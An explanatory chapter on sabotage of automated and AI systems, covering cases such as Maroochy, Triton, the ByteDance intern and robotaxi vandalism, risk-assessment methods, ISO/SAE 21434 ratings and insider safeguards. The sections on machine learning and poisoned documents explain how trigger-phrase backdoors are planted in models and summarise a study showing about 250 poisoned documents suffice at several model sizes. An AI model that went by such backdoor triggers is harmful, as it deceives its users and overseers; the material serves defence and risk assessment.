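A saboteur wants the system to fail, do harm or stop working, unlike McGee, who was reaching for his phone and did not want his car to hit anyone.

### Aim and motive

Whether an act is sabotage depends on what the person was trying to bring about, whatever their motive, which could be revenge, money, politics or boredom. If one employee disables a warehouse robot to protest against job losses and another does it to help a competitor, both have committed sabotage. A failed attempt also counts, because the saboteur had the same aim.

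Misuse for convenience, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel, lacks that aim, but pranks can be harder to classify. A teenager who jumps in front of a robotaxi to watch it brake is relying on the car to work properly, so the prank is dangerous but isn't sabotage. If the teenager then stands there for ten minutes to keep the car stuck, that is minor sabotage, even if it's done for fun.

Thieves usually want the system they steal from to keep working. In 2026, a US judge sentenced Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to just under a year in prison for stealing trade secrets. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had copied more than 500 confidential files, including some about the data centres where Google trains AI models. Copying files doesn't stop a data centre, but stolen plans can help someone attack it later, so a company should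 keep investigating a theft even if nothing has broken.

Security testers may do exactly what an attacker would do. In the Queensland Audit Office's *Security of critical water infrastructure*, auditors looked for weaknesses in the Australian state's water control systems, exploited them, and checked whether the owners could detect a breach and recover from it. This was not sabotage, because the auditors were authorized to run the tests and wanted the owners to fix the weaknesses. Testers who go beyond the agreed limits lose that authority, though this may be a use error rather than sabotage.

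The Queensland Audit Office also names curious people with technical skills as a threat, alongside terrorists and malicious insiders. Someone who breaks into a pumping station's controls just to look around may stop a pump by accident, which is not sabotage even though the break-in is illegal.

### Actors and targets

Saboteurs differ in what they can reach. Bystanders can usually reach only the machine and its sensors, but they need no technical skill and there may be thousands of them. Outsiders first have to gain access, unless the system takes in data from places where anyone can write, such as the public web. Insiders may not have to break in, because their jobs give them access. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 used controls he was authorized to operate. Insiders also know which faults their colleagues consider normal.

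| What the saboteur attacks | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The physical machine | A crowd smashes a delivery robot | The company loses the robot, and people nearby may get hurt |
| Its sensors | A vandal paints over a camera | The robot stops or fails to see a child |
| Its training data | A dismissed analyst alters past fraud records | The bank's next model lets some frauds through |
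| Its inputs | A competitor supplies false market prices | A pricing system sells at a loss |
| Its safety functions | An intruder disables an emergency shutdown | The next dangerous fault goes unchecked |
| The people supervising it | A caller posing as a manager tells an operator to ignore an alarm | Nobody responds to a real emergency |

Nagy and Miller sort attacks on AI-enabled weapons by their effect. An adversary may take control of the system, corrupt its output, jam it or shut it down, or gain access to its information. Gaining access to information is espionage, not sabotage, unless the adversary uses the information to make the weapon fail.

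### The Maroochy sewage releases

In February 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms did not reach the central computer, which lost contact with some of the 142 pumping stations. Somebody was sending false radio messages to the system, which had no AI but acted on the messages it received.

Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, identify the attacker as Vitek Boden. He had been a site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the equipment, until he resigned in December 1999. The council then refused to hire him, and he decided to take revenge on both. He went out to interfere with the system on at least 46 occasions up to 23 April, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. The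 sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black. It did so much damage because of where it went, since the amount spilled was only about half an hour's flow for sewers that carried about 35 million litres a day.

The engineers first blamed installation errors and reinstalled all the software, but the settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself. An investigator from Hunter Watertech recorded the radio traffic and found a way to recognise and exclude the false messages. The attacker responded by changing the messages and briefly shutting the investigator's computer out of the network, which an ordinary fault would not have done.

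At his trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or the council's own staff could have caused some of the messages. Two engineers testified that staff had sent some of the unusual messages, but while trying to repair the damage. The court sentenced Boden to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss describe his arrest both as a coincidence after a traffic violation and as the result of police surveillance, so it is unclear how much the investigation contributed to it.

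They also call Boden the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the council. By the time of the attacks he no longer had any legitimate access, so strictly he was an outsider with an insider's knowledge. This distinction matters when choosing safeguards, because a company can end a former worker's access by taking back equipment and cancelling passwords, but it can't remove what the worker knows. The council's contract also lacked adequate security requirements for the contractor and its staff.

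### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers got into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy notes that earlier reports had identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers installed malware that could stop the system from working or make it behave unsafely.

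Disabling a safety function hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. In the earlier tank example, an attacker who secretly disabled the automatic shut-off would raise the rate of overflows from once in 10,000 years to once in 100, and the company might run the tank for decades without noticing. An attacker who could also make the controller overfill the tank would not have to wait for another fault, and only the operator's response to the alarm could then prevent an overflow.

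The plant escaped harm because the attackers made programming errors. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically, as designed. The attackers had used the software in June and again in August, so the June attempt evidently did not lead to their removal. After the August attack they broke in again to collect information on how the plant had responded. The FBI calls Triton the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and deaths if a plant began to run unsafely.

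In March 2022, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes two emergency shutdowns and later, unsuccessful attempts to hack a US company that owned similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations. The US government has separately and publicly blamed the institute, but what happened at the plant is better established than who did it.

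### What machine learning adds

The Triton attackers had to alter the safety controllers' programming. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data, so saboteurs can also change its behaviour by changing the data. An engineer who then checks the program's code will find nothing wrong with it.

The change may also stay hidden. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose a saboteur gives a hospital's scan-reading model a backdoor that makes it report any scan with a certain mark as normal. However many ordinary scans the hospital tested it on, the model would seem as accurate as before, because none of them would carry the mark. Tampering that made the model worse on all scans would be much easier to detect.

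### How many poisoned documents it takes

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Putting harmful material into that text is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave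 normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Some earlier researchers had assumed that attackers controlled 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

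Souly and colleagues also gave one model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and trained others to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the attacks' success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the training data.

The main result concerns gibberish, which is a nuisance but not very dangerous. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The most capable commercial models are presumably far larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before release. Some might not survive it, since further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

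The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training text themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past a company's selection and filtering, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them. Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. That advantage depends on having a good way to search. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the largest model's training text would contain 260 million of them. Someone who read 100,000 chosen at random would have only about a 9% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

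A company therefore can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection. But the experiments don't show that 250 web pages could turn a current commercial model into a weapon.

### The ByteDance intern

Insiders who work on training can disrupt it directly. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said he had "maliciously interfered" with model training in a research project but had not affected its commercial projects or large models. It also said reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were grossly exaggerated, according to Shine's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle*.

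ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleged that he had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024).

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his own account in October 2026, after raising nearly $30 million for a start-up. Former teammates answered with a document that contradicts him on most points. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), compares the two:

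| | Tian | Former teammates |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | About ten days | Four months |
| What he did | Intervened by hand about five times | Disrupted two projects persistently |
| Whose work suffered | One intern's | The research group's and that of some infrastructure engineers |

Tian says the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays an interview with Bloomberg, reports that Tian wanted to free computing power for other researchers and now accepts that he was wrong. Even by his own account this was sabotage, because he deliberately made someone else's programs stall or stop, and the dispute is about how much he did and why.

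Three former colleagues signed the document. Two of them were joint first authors of one of the affected projects, so they should know what happened to it, but they also have a grievance. 凤凰网 checked the signatories' identities, which makes the document more credible but does not verify the login records and code it describes.

The first court found a breach of contract and awarded 500,000 yuan, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026. The company's public statements and its lawsuit differ on how large the damage was, since it wanted customers to think the damage was small and the court to think it was large.

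As in Maroochy, the trouble at first looked like ordinary faults. When many processors train a model together and a few occasionally behave oddly, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. Ruling these out one by one takes time. The teammates say they found the altered code by chance on 30 July, and that Tian attended meetings where the team tried to find the cause. If so, he was able to mislead the people investigating the problem as well as damage their work.

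### A deletion in Beijing

Another insider case is harder to classify. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. An engineer named Wang worked in a company's AI drama department, which had moved its data to new servers. The company told staff they no longer had permission to use the old ones, and Wang confirmed receiving the message.

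On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old servers anyway, started deleting the AI games department's files and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before anyone stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models and their training material, and halted the department's projects. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal in June 2026.

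Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), prosecutors found that he had promised to run an acquaintance's models on the company's computers and concluded that he wanted to free storage space for those models. On that view, deleting worthless files would have suited him just as well, and stopping the games department's work was a consequence of his plan but not its purpose. The case would then be misuse with very serious results.

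If Wang knew what the files were, he chose to destroy a colleague's working system to get what he wanted, and it is hard to call the loss a side effect. An assessor can see what went wrong without settling what he intended. Wang's old password still worked about four weeks after the last notice telling staff to move, and cancelling it would have stopped him.

### Robotaxis and traffic cones

In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis in San Francisco. Each car stopped until someone removed the cone. State regulators were about to vote on expanding robotaxi services, and the group wanted to draw attention to robotaxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Waymo, one of the companies affected, called it vandalism.

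The activists could say that they did no lasting damage and exposed a real weakness, as a security tester would. But the companies had not agreed to a test, and the activists wanted to stop the cars. This made the protest a mild form of sabotage, whether or not it was justified. Handing out leaflets or refusing to ride in the cars would have been protest without sabotage.

Where the car stops matters more to an assessor. A robotaxi stopped in a quiet side street is a nuisance, but one stopped outside a fire station could delay an ambulance, which is the harm the activists were complaining about. The cones also worked because the cars were cautious and stopped when something was wrong. That is usually the safe choice, but it lets any bystander stop the car.

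Other people have used that caution against passengers. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver might have reversed or driven around them, but the car waited. The men meant to stop the car, so their act meets the definition of sabotage, but their real target was the passenger.

Some attacks have been much more destructive. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded at least 21 incidents involving Waymo vans in about two years ending in 2018, when the vans still had people at the wheel. The attackers threw stones and slashed tyres, and one man pointed a gun. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo car's windows and set it on fire. That June, someone slashed the tyres of 17 Waymo cars in three days, according to prosecutors. During protests against immigration raids in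 Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars, and the company suspended its service downtown.

These attackers had little in common. The protesters in Los Angeles were angry mainly about immigration policy, and may have attacked the cars because they were within reach. A company that planned only for opponents of robotaxis would have been unprepared for them. News coverage favours burning cars, so it is a poor guide to how often people attack robotaxis or how much damage a typical attack does. A fire in an empty car mostly costs the company money, but it could kill a passenger if one were inside.

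### Employees who undermine workplace AI

In a widely quoted 2025 survey, 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, ran the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence, questioning 1,600 US office workers, half of them executives. Writer had a commercial interest in the subject, since companies worried about resistance might pay for tools and advice that promise to overcome it.

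The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its funding. Writer's example of sabotage was refusing to use AI tools or their output. An employee who ignores a chatbot may be breaking an instruction, but isn't making the chatbot fail. If the output is often wrong, ignoring it may even show skill. The 31% figure therefore can't be used to estimate what share of employees deliberately damage AI systems.

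Bad training data can come from sabotage, misuse or honest mistakes, and it may not be possible to tell which from the data alone. Suppose an insurer asks 100 claims handlers to label 1,000 old claims each, to train a model that will take over part of their work. Three of them deliberately give false labels because they fear for their jobs, which is sabotage. A fourth is behind schedule and labels claims without reading them, which is misuse. The rest try to label the claims properly but get 4% wrong.

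The three saboteurs could do more damage with up to 3,000 false labels than the honest handlers do with about 3,840. Honest mistakes tend to vary, while the saboteurs could choose all of theirs to teach the model the same false rule. The insurer could have two people label some of the same claims and look for handlers who repeatedly disagree with the others in the same way. It should then ask those handlers why, because one of them may be the only person who knows how to recognise a certain type of fraud.

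Some employees enter false data to get a better result. For example, a nurse might enter a lower weight for a patient with failing kidneys because the dosing software sets doses too high for such patients. The nurse wants the patient to get a safe dose, so this isn't sabotage. But the false weight stays in the record, where it may mislead the next doctor or end up in a model's training data. Punishing the nurse as a saboteur would discourage others from reporting the fault in the software.

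### Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported seeing the cursor move across his screen. The setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. The local sheriff said an intruder had tried to poison the water. He added that the chemical would have taken more than a day to reach anyone and that other checks would have detected it.

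In 2023, Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called the incident a "non-event". He said investigators had concluded that the employee credited with saving the plant had probably changed the setting himself by mistake. The FBI said only that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident.

The FBI's statement doesn't prove that the employee made an error. Investigators may fail to find evidence of an intruder because nobody broke in, or because the plant kept poor records. Staff at Oldsmar reportedly shared a password for remote access, so a login record would not have shown who used it. The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether the operator responded skillfully to an intruder or corrected his own use error.

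A count of attacks on water plants based on news reports would probably include Oldsmar, and would leave out any attack that engineers still blame on faulty equipment, as they first did in Maroochy. The Oldsmar plant could reduce the risk without knowing the cause. If its controls rejected any setting far above the normal dose, they would stop a careless employee and an intruder who had only the operator's access. An intruder who could also change the limit could still raise the dose, so the plant would have to protect the limit separately.

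## Assessing sabotage

Even with a complete list of past attacks on water plants, Oldsmar could not tell how likely the next one is, because a saboteur can choose which plant to attack, wait for a good moment, and change plans after noticing a new lock on the gate. Engineers can learn more from past pump failures, because pumps of the same make wear out at a fairly steady rate.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

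*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented example in which records of past attacks lead a defender to protect against the wrong kind of attack. The defender has records of 2,111 attacks by two methods, A and B, and can afford better protection against only one of them. The defender does not know that some of the attackers are well trained and the others are not.

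| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed almost twice as often with method B as with method A. Method A still succeeds about four times as often overall, but only because the well-trained attackers mostly used it. The defender sees only the totals and so strengthens the protection against A. If this made everyone switch to B, and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,029.

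The example does not explain why well-trained attackers used A a thousand times if B works so much better for them. Perhaps a successful attack with A does more damage, or perhaps they tried B too rarely to learn that it works better. Either way, they might not switch to B as readily as the argument requires. The example proves that a record can mislead a defender, but not that it usually does.

Attackers may also react to the assessment itself. Brown and Cox describe a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too likely to fail. That leaves the third, which the attacker carries out. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, and the ranking would then correctly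 predict the attack even if the defender had made it at random.

Past frequencies are more useful for attacks that need no planning and that many unconnected people commit. A robotaxi company whose cars had their tyres slashed ten times last year can reasonably budget for a similar number this year, but it can't use that figure to estimate the chance that someone will tamper with its software.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

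Many assessors of deliberate attacks use a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If a pumping station has a 10% chance of an attack each year, half of attacks would succeed, and a successful attack would cost $2 million, the risk is $100,000 a year. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a method for US infrastructure that multiplies these factors. According to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, the US water sector's standard risk models developed from the same formula.

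Louis Anthony Cox, co-author of the example above, had disputed several of the formula's premises three years earlier in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008). The numbers in the next three paragraphs are illustrations and do not come from Cox.

An assessor who multiplies average values has to assume that they vary independently. Suppose a warehouse alarm is off on one night in ten. A burglar always succeeds on those nights and succeeds 10% of the time on the others, so the average vulnerability is 19%. But a burglar who can tell when the alarm is off and waits for such a night succeeds every time. Brown and Cox make the same point about an attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. The assessor can correct the result by estimating vulnerability for the night the burglar would choose, but that requires working out how the burglar decides,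 which is what Cox was asking for.

Adding up the risks of separate sites can also give a false total. If two pumping stations can each carry a town's whole flow, losing one does little harm but losing both floods the town, so assessing each station separately leaves out the worst outcome. Brown and Cox make a similar objection about power grids, where the loss of a substation matters mainly if it leads to a blackout. An assessor could add the loss of both stations as a scenario, but this becomes harder with more stations, since 100 stations make 4,950 pairs.

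A defender can't decide where to spend money from a ranking of risks alone. If a million dollars would cut one site's risk from 100 to 95 and another's from 60 to 20, the defender should start with the second site, even though it ranks lower. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) takes the probabilistic approach and estimates the likelihood of threats, but it ends with a benefit-cost assessment of the possible measures. This answers Cox's objection, provided the assessor estimates the threat again after each measure, since attackers may switch targets.

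Cox also considered the numbers themselves subjective and ambiguous. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the actions of other nations, combatants and political leaders slightly worse than random guessing would. The risk analyst Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues in 2010, objected and pointed to a US military forecasting project that aimed for 80% accuracy. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), the pair replied with an evaluation of that project. Simple models had come close to the target largely by assuming that the past would continue, and such models miss every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, someone who predicts "no attack" every year for a plant attacked once in 20 years is right 95% of the time but never predicts the attack.

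The comparison with random guessing now looks too harsh as a general claim. In forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, Tetlock and others found people who predicted political events much better than chance. But those forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right, while someone assessing the risk of insider sabotage at one warehouse may wait decades for a single result.

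### What the attacker knows

The deepest disagreement is about whether the probability of an attack is the same kind of thing as the probability of equipment failure. Ezell and colleagues assumed that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and saw no fundamental difference between terrorism and engineering in this respect. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have.

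They illustrate this with an attacker who will strike one of two port cities. An attack would have a 30% chance of succeeding in city A and a 60% chance in city B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would reduce the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both cities lightly, which would reduce them to 200,000 in either city.

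If the attacker has no more information than the defender, the attacker will choose B. Heavy protection of B would save an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 for light protection of both. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker turns to A. Protecting only B still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting both lightly now saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The better plan depends on what the attacker can learn, which a single threat number for each city doesn't show.

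Brown and Cox reach the figure of 576,000 by multiplying probabilities and losses, so their example counts only against assigning probabilities without thinking through how the attacker will decide. They accept this in their reply, writing that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how analysts do it. Ezell also complained that toy examples don't prove Brown and Cox's methods would work on real problems. As Brown and Cox say, one counterexample refutes the claim that a formula always ranks risks correctly, but Ezell is right that it doesn't show the alternative can handle thousands of targets.

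### Two sites and one budget

Cox instead proposes working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence for which that response does the least damage. Suppose an attack would cost a company 100 at its main warehouse and 60 at a smaller one. Spending the whole budget on the main warehouse would cut the loss there to 20, while splitting the budget would cut the loss to 45 at either site.

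| Plan | Loss at main site | Loss at smaller site | Expected loss at 50:50 | Loss if the attacker picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Protect the main site | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Split the budget | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With a fixed 50:50 chance of attack at each site, protecting the main warehouse halves the expected loss, from 80 to 40. If the attacker instead picks the site where the loss would be greatest, the same protection reduces the loss only from 100 to 60, because the attacker moves to the smaller site. Splitting the budget between the sites gives a loss of 45 in both cases, so the company should protect the main warehouse if the odds are fixed at 50:50 but split the budget if the attacker adapts.

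An assessor who uses the 50:50 figure assumes that protecting a site has no effect on where the attack happens. That would suit a lightning strike, or a vandal who picks the nearest building. An assessor who uses the worst outcome assumes that the attacker can see the protection, knows how much damage an attack would do at each site, can reach both, and wants to do as much damage as possible. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, which recommends investments by minimising the maximum expected damage, explicitly assumes that attackers can see defences on a national scale. In both warehouse calculations, exactly one attack happens and it succeeds.

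It is cautious to assume the worst case. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* notes that a defender who plans to minimise deaths does better than planned if the attacker turns out to want something else. If the attacker attacks the main warehouse without knowing it is protected, the loss is only 20. The company might therefore want to keep its protection secret, though visible protection could persuade an attacker to give up altogether. *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk* found, in a study of imaginary ports, that whether secret or visible protection is better depends on how attackers perceive and rank their targets.

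The company can choose a plan without knowing exactly how likely the attacker is to adapt. If q is the chance that the attacker adapts, protecting only the main warehouse leaves an expected loss of 40 + 20q, and splitting the budget leaves 45. Splitting is better whenever q is above 25%, so experts who disagree about whether q is 40% or 90% can still agree to split the budget.

### Rating attacks under ISO/SAE 21434

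ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard on cybersecurity in road vehicles, has analysts rate how difficult an attack would be and how bad its result would be. This lets them compare attacks without guessing how often people will attempt them. Carmakers use the standard to help meet UN Regulation 155, which requires them to manage the risk of cyberattacks on their vehicles.

The method works on other machines too. Imagine a warehouse with 40 self-driving forklifts, each of which uses a camera and an AI model to detect people and slow down. An analyst would go through these steps:

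1. List the assets, meaning whatever has value and needs protection, such as the model, the camera images, the software updates and the emergency stop.
2. Describe damage scenarios, such as a forklift hitting a worker at full speed.
3. Rate the impact of each as severe, major, moderate or negligible, with separate ratings for safety, money, operation and privacy.
4. Describe threat scenarios that could cause the damage, such as someone altering the model so that it ignores people.
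5. Trace the attack paths, the routes by which a person could do this, and rate their feasibility.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide on treatment, which means avoiding, reducing, sharing or retaining the risk.

For feasibility, the standard offers a points system as an example. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
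| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

Feasibility is high for a total of up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24 and very low for 25 or more. Here is how an analyst might rate three attacks on the forklifts, using invented judgements and the standard's example table of risk values:

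| | Outsider alters an update | Visitor covers a camera | Technician alters an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |
| Impact | Severe | Moderate | Severe |
| Risk value | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Covering the camera is the easiest attack, but it has only a moderate impact because the forklift stops when its camera is blocked. The technician is the greatest risk. The company could avoid some of the risk by turning off remote updates, or share it through insurance. It could make tampering harder by having the forklifts reject any update without a valid digital signature. It could also reduce the impact by fitting a simple laser scanner that stops the forklift near any obstacle, regardless of the model's output. The scanner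 helps against all three attacks, even if the analyst rated them wrongly, as long as a tampered update can't disable it. For infrastructure, Brown and Cox similarly recommend calculating where money would most improve resilience instead of guessing where the risk is greatest.

The ratings describe how difficult an attack is, so the analyst doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. But a high rating doesn't predict that an attack will happen, because even an easy attack may never be tried. The ratings also leave out how attackers respond to protection. Once the company has secured its updates, the analyst should look for the next easiest route to the same damage and rate the threat scenario by that route. Ratings can go out of date suddenly, for example if someone publishes a tool that lets a layman do what used to require an expert.

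### How consistently analysts rate attacks

Analysts can disagree sharply about the same attack, because few people could say with confidence whether an untried attack would take one month or six. Suppose a second analyst thinks an outsider could alter an update within one month instead of six. The time score drops from 17 to 4, which lowers the total from 30 to 17. Feasibility then rises from very low to medium, and the risk value rises from 2 to 4.

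ISO/SAE 21434 also allows analysts to rate feasibility with parts of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scheme for rating weaknesses in software. In a 2024 study, Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that some aspects of common weaknesses were rated inconsistently. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to weaknesses they had already rated in the main study. Since the same person can rate the same weakness differently on two occasions, a company should not read much into a small difference between two analysts' ratings.

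That study doesn't directly test the five-factor points system, although both schemes require similar judgements about access and difficulty. A company could run its own inexpensive test by having three analysts rate the same 20 attack paths independently, then counting how often their differences would change the decision on treatment. A difference between risk values of 4 and 5 may not matter if the company would act on either, but a difference between 2 and 4 does, and the analysts should explain their reasons to each other before anyone averages the scores.

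Analysts can agree on ratings that are wrong, so the company could also hire authorised testers to attempt some of the attacks and compare how long the testers take with the analysts' estimates. These tests can reveal more than a fourth analyst would. For example, testers might get in within a week by a route that every analyst rated as taking six months.

### When the saboteur already has access

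The points system is less useful for assessing insiders. A technician already has the knowledge, opportunity and equipment, so almost any attack they could make gets a high feasibility rating, and the company can't use the ratings to decide what to fix. It learns more by asking how much damage one person could do before someone else had to agree or was likely to notice.

A record without sabotage gives little reassurance. If a warehouse company could expect one case of insider sabotage every four years on average, it would still have about an 8% chance of going ten years without any. Predicting which employees will turn hostile is not much more reliable. Suppose one in 1,000 employees will commit sabotage, and a screening test identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 employees, the test would flag nine saboteurs and about 500 innocent people. Safeguards that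 apply to every employee avoid this problem because they don't require the company to identify saboteurs in advance.

Under separation of duties, no one person can carry out every step of a dangerous task. A technician might prepare an update for the forklifts but be unable to release it. A two-person rule requires two people to approve or perform the same step together. Both measures force a saboteur to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

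The value of requiring a colleague's approval depends on which colleague gives it. Suppose ten employees can approve updates. Nine of them miss 5% of harmful ones, and the tenth, who approves almost everything, misses 80%. The average is 12.5%, but a saboteur who can choose the approver will go to the careless one and succeed 80% of the time, so an assessor who uses the average will underestimate the risk. Assigning approvers at random lowers the saboteur's success rate to 12.5%, and removing the careless approver lowers it to 5%.

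Logging can help a company stop sabotage sooner and may deter people who expect to get caught, but it doesn't block harmful actions. The log has to link each action to one person, which the shared password at Oldsmar would have prevented. Insiders must not be able to edit the log, and someone outside their team should read it, because a saboteur may be helping to investigate the fault. The ByteDance intern's former teammates allege that this happened there. The company should also decide how often someone will check the log. If a supervisor reads it every Friday, a harmful update released on Monday could run for four days.

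Limits on what one person can do are probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because they work even if everyone else is careless. The warehouse could send each update to two forklifts a day before the other 38, so that an obviously harmful update affects two machines instead of 40. But a backdoor that waits for a trigger could pass this trial, which is another reason to keep the laser scanner. In the Beijing case, Wang deleted about five terabytes an hour. If the servers had held any deletion above one terabyte until a colleague approved it, the company might have kept most of its data.

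An assessor can express the result as a maximum loss for each role. If a technician acting alone can affect two forklifts for a day, but the administrator of the update service can affect all 40 for a week, the company should start with the administrator, however trustworthy that person seems. The assessor should calculate this loss from the access people actually have, which often differs from the access in their job descriptions. Wang's old password gave access that no current job required, as did the equipment and knowledge that Boden took when he left his job at Maroochy.

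### Article 15 and the draft standard

In the EU, the AI Act and the law on machinery both require protection against some kinds of sabotage. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against these:

- data poisoning
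- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data
- flaws in the model.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits outsiders better than employees. A technician who alters a model through a company-provided account is not clearly unauthorised or a third party. Article 15's list of attacks doesn't specify who carries them out, so a provider would be unwise to leave insiders out of its assessment. The article's duties apply from the same dates as those in Article 9, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

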